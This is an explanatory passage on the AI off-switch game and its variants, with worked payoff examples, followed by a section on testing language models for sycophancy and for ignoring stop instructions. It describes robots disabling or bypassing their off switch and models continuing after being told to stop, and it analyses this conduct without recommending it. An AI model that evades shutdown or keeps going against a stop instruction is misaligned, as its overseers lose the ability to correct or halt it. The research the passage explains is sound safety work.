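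Confidence makes the robot tolerate much less human error. If it is 95% sure that the first action is worth +4, going ahead is worth 3.5 and waiting is worth 3.8 − 4.1e. It then waits only if the human's error rate, e, is below about 7%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Only the car knows what it is supposed to do, so it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. That seems right for a toddler, but an overconfident machine would also go ahead without waiting for its own engineers.

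Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because it then hardly ever does anything useful without asking. In the simulations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

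### What the game leaves out

The game assumes what people most need to ensure, that the robot already wants what is best for the human, so her decision matters to its goals by design. The chess robot also knows less than the roboticist about what the roboticist wants, but it has no reason to find out. The result is therefore far more useful to people still designing a machine than to people dealing with one that already has other goals.

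Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if the robot has other ways to learn what the human wants, it might disable its off switch, find out, and decide for itself. Once the robot is certain that the first action is worth +4, going ahead is worth 4, while waiting for a human who errs 40% of the time is worth 2.4.

A further assumption is that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and proves that a robot acting in the human's interests may then avoid being switched off, even by a perfectly rational human. A small example with four equally likely cases shows how. The robot knows which job it is about to do, and the human knows only whether the site is quiet or busy.

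| | Quiet site | Busy site |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | −1 | +4 |
| Job B | +6 | −6 |

Suppose the robot always waits and can't tell her which job it has. At a quiet site she should allow the job, since it is worth +2.5 on average, and at a busy site she should stop it, since it is worth −1. The average result over the four cases is 1.25. If the robot instead waits only before job B and does job A without asking, the average rises to 2.25. The robot then bypasses her half the time, even though neither of them has made a mistake and their goals are the same.

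If the robot could send her a single bit indicating which job it had, she would allow only job A at busy sites and job B at quiet ones. Always waiting would then yield 2.5, and the robot would have no reason to bypass her. A better channel solves the problem in this example, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* warns that simple attempts to make an AI defer, such as giving the human more information, can backfire.

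Real machines also have to estimate what people want from what people tell them. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human signals her preferences and the robot uses a machine learning model to estimate how much she values each outcome. When her rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if its estimate includes some uncertainty, and even then it may not. A model that treats its best guess as certain would therefore be a poor choice for such a robot. The analysis covers a single exchange. In practice, a person who sees that the robot has misunderstood her could try again if it hasn't already disabled the switch.

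### Language models under argument

Language models sometimes change an answer when a user objects to it, but this alone doesn't show that they weigh reasons. Training that rewards answers people like can also teach a model to agree with anyone who complains, regardless of their argument.

Researchers can test whether a model is being persuaded or yielding to pressure by asking it questions whose answers they know, then replying with a sound objection, an unsound objection of the same length and tone, or a bare "Are you sure?" A model that changes its answer equally often in all three cases is responding to pressure, while one that changes it mainly after the sound objection is at least partly being persuaded. The test has to include questions the model first answered correctly, because otherwise a model that always changes its answer would look reasonable.

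Changing a model's answer to a factual question is easier than changing its goal. Models able to read an instruction to stop have not always complied. A model might continue because it doubts that the sender is entitled to give the instruction, or because finishing its task serves its goal better than stopping would. To find out which, researchers could give the same instruction with and without proof of who sent it. If the model stops only when given proof, it probably doubted the sender. If it accepts the proof and continues anyway, more evidence about the sender won't help, and its makers will have to change its goal or stop it by other means.
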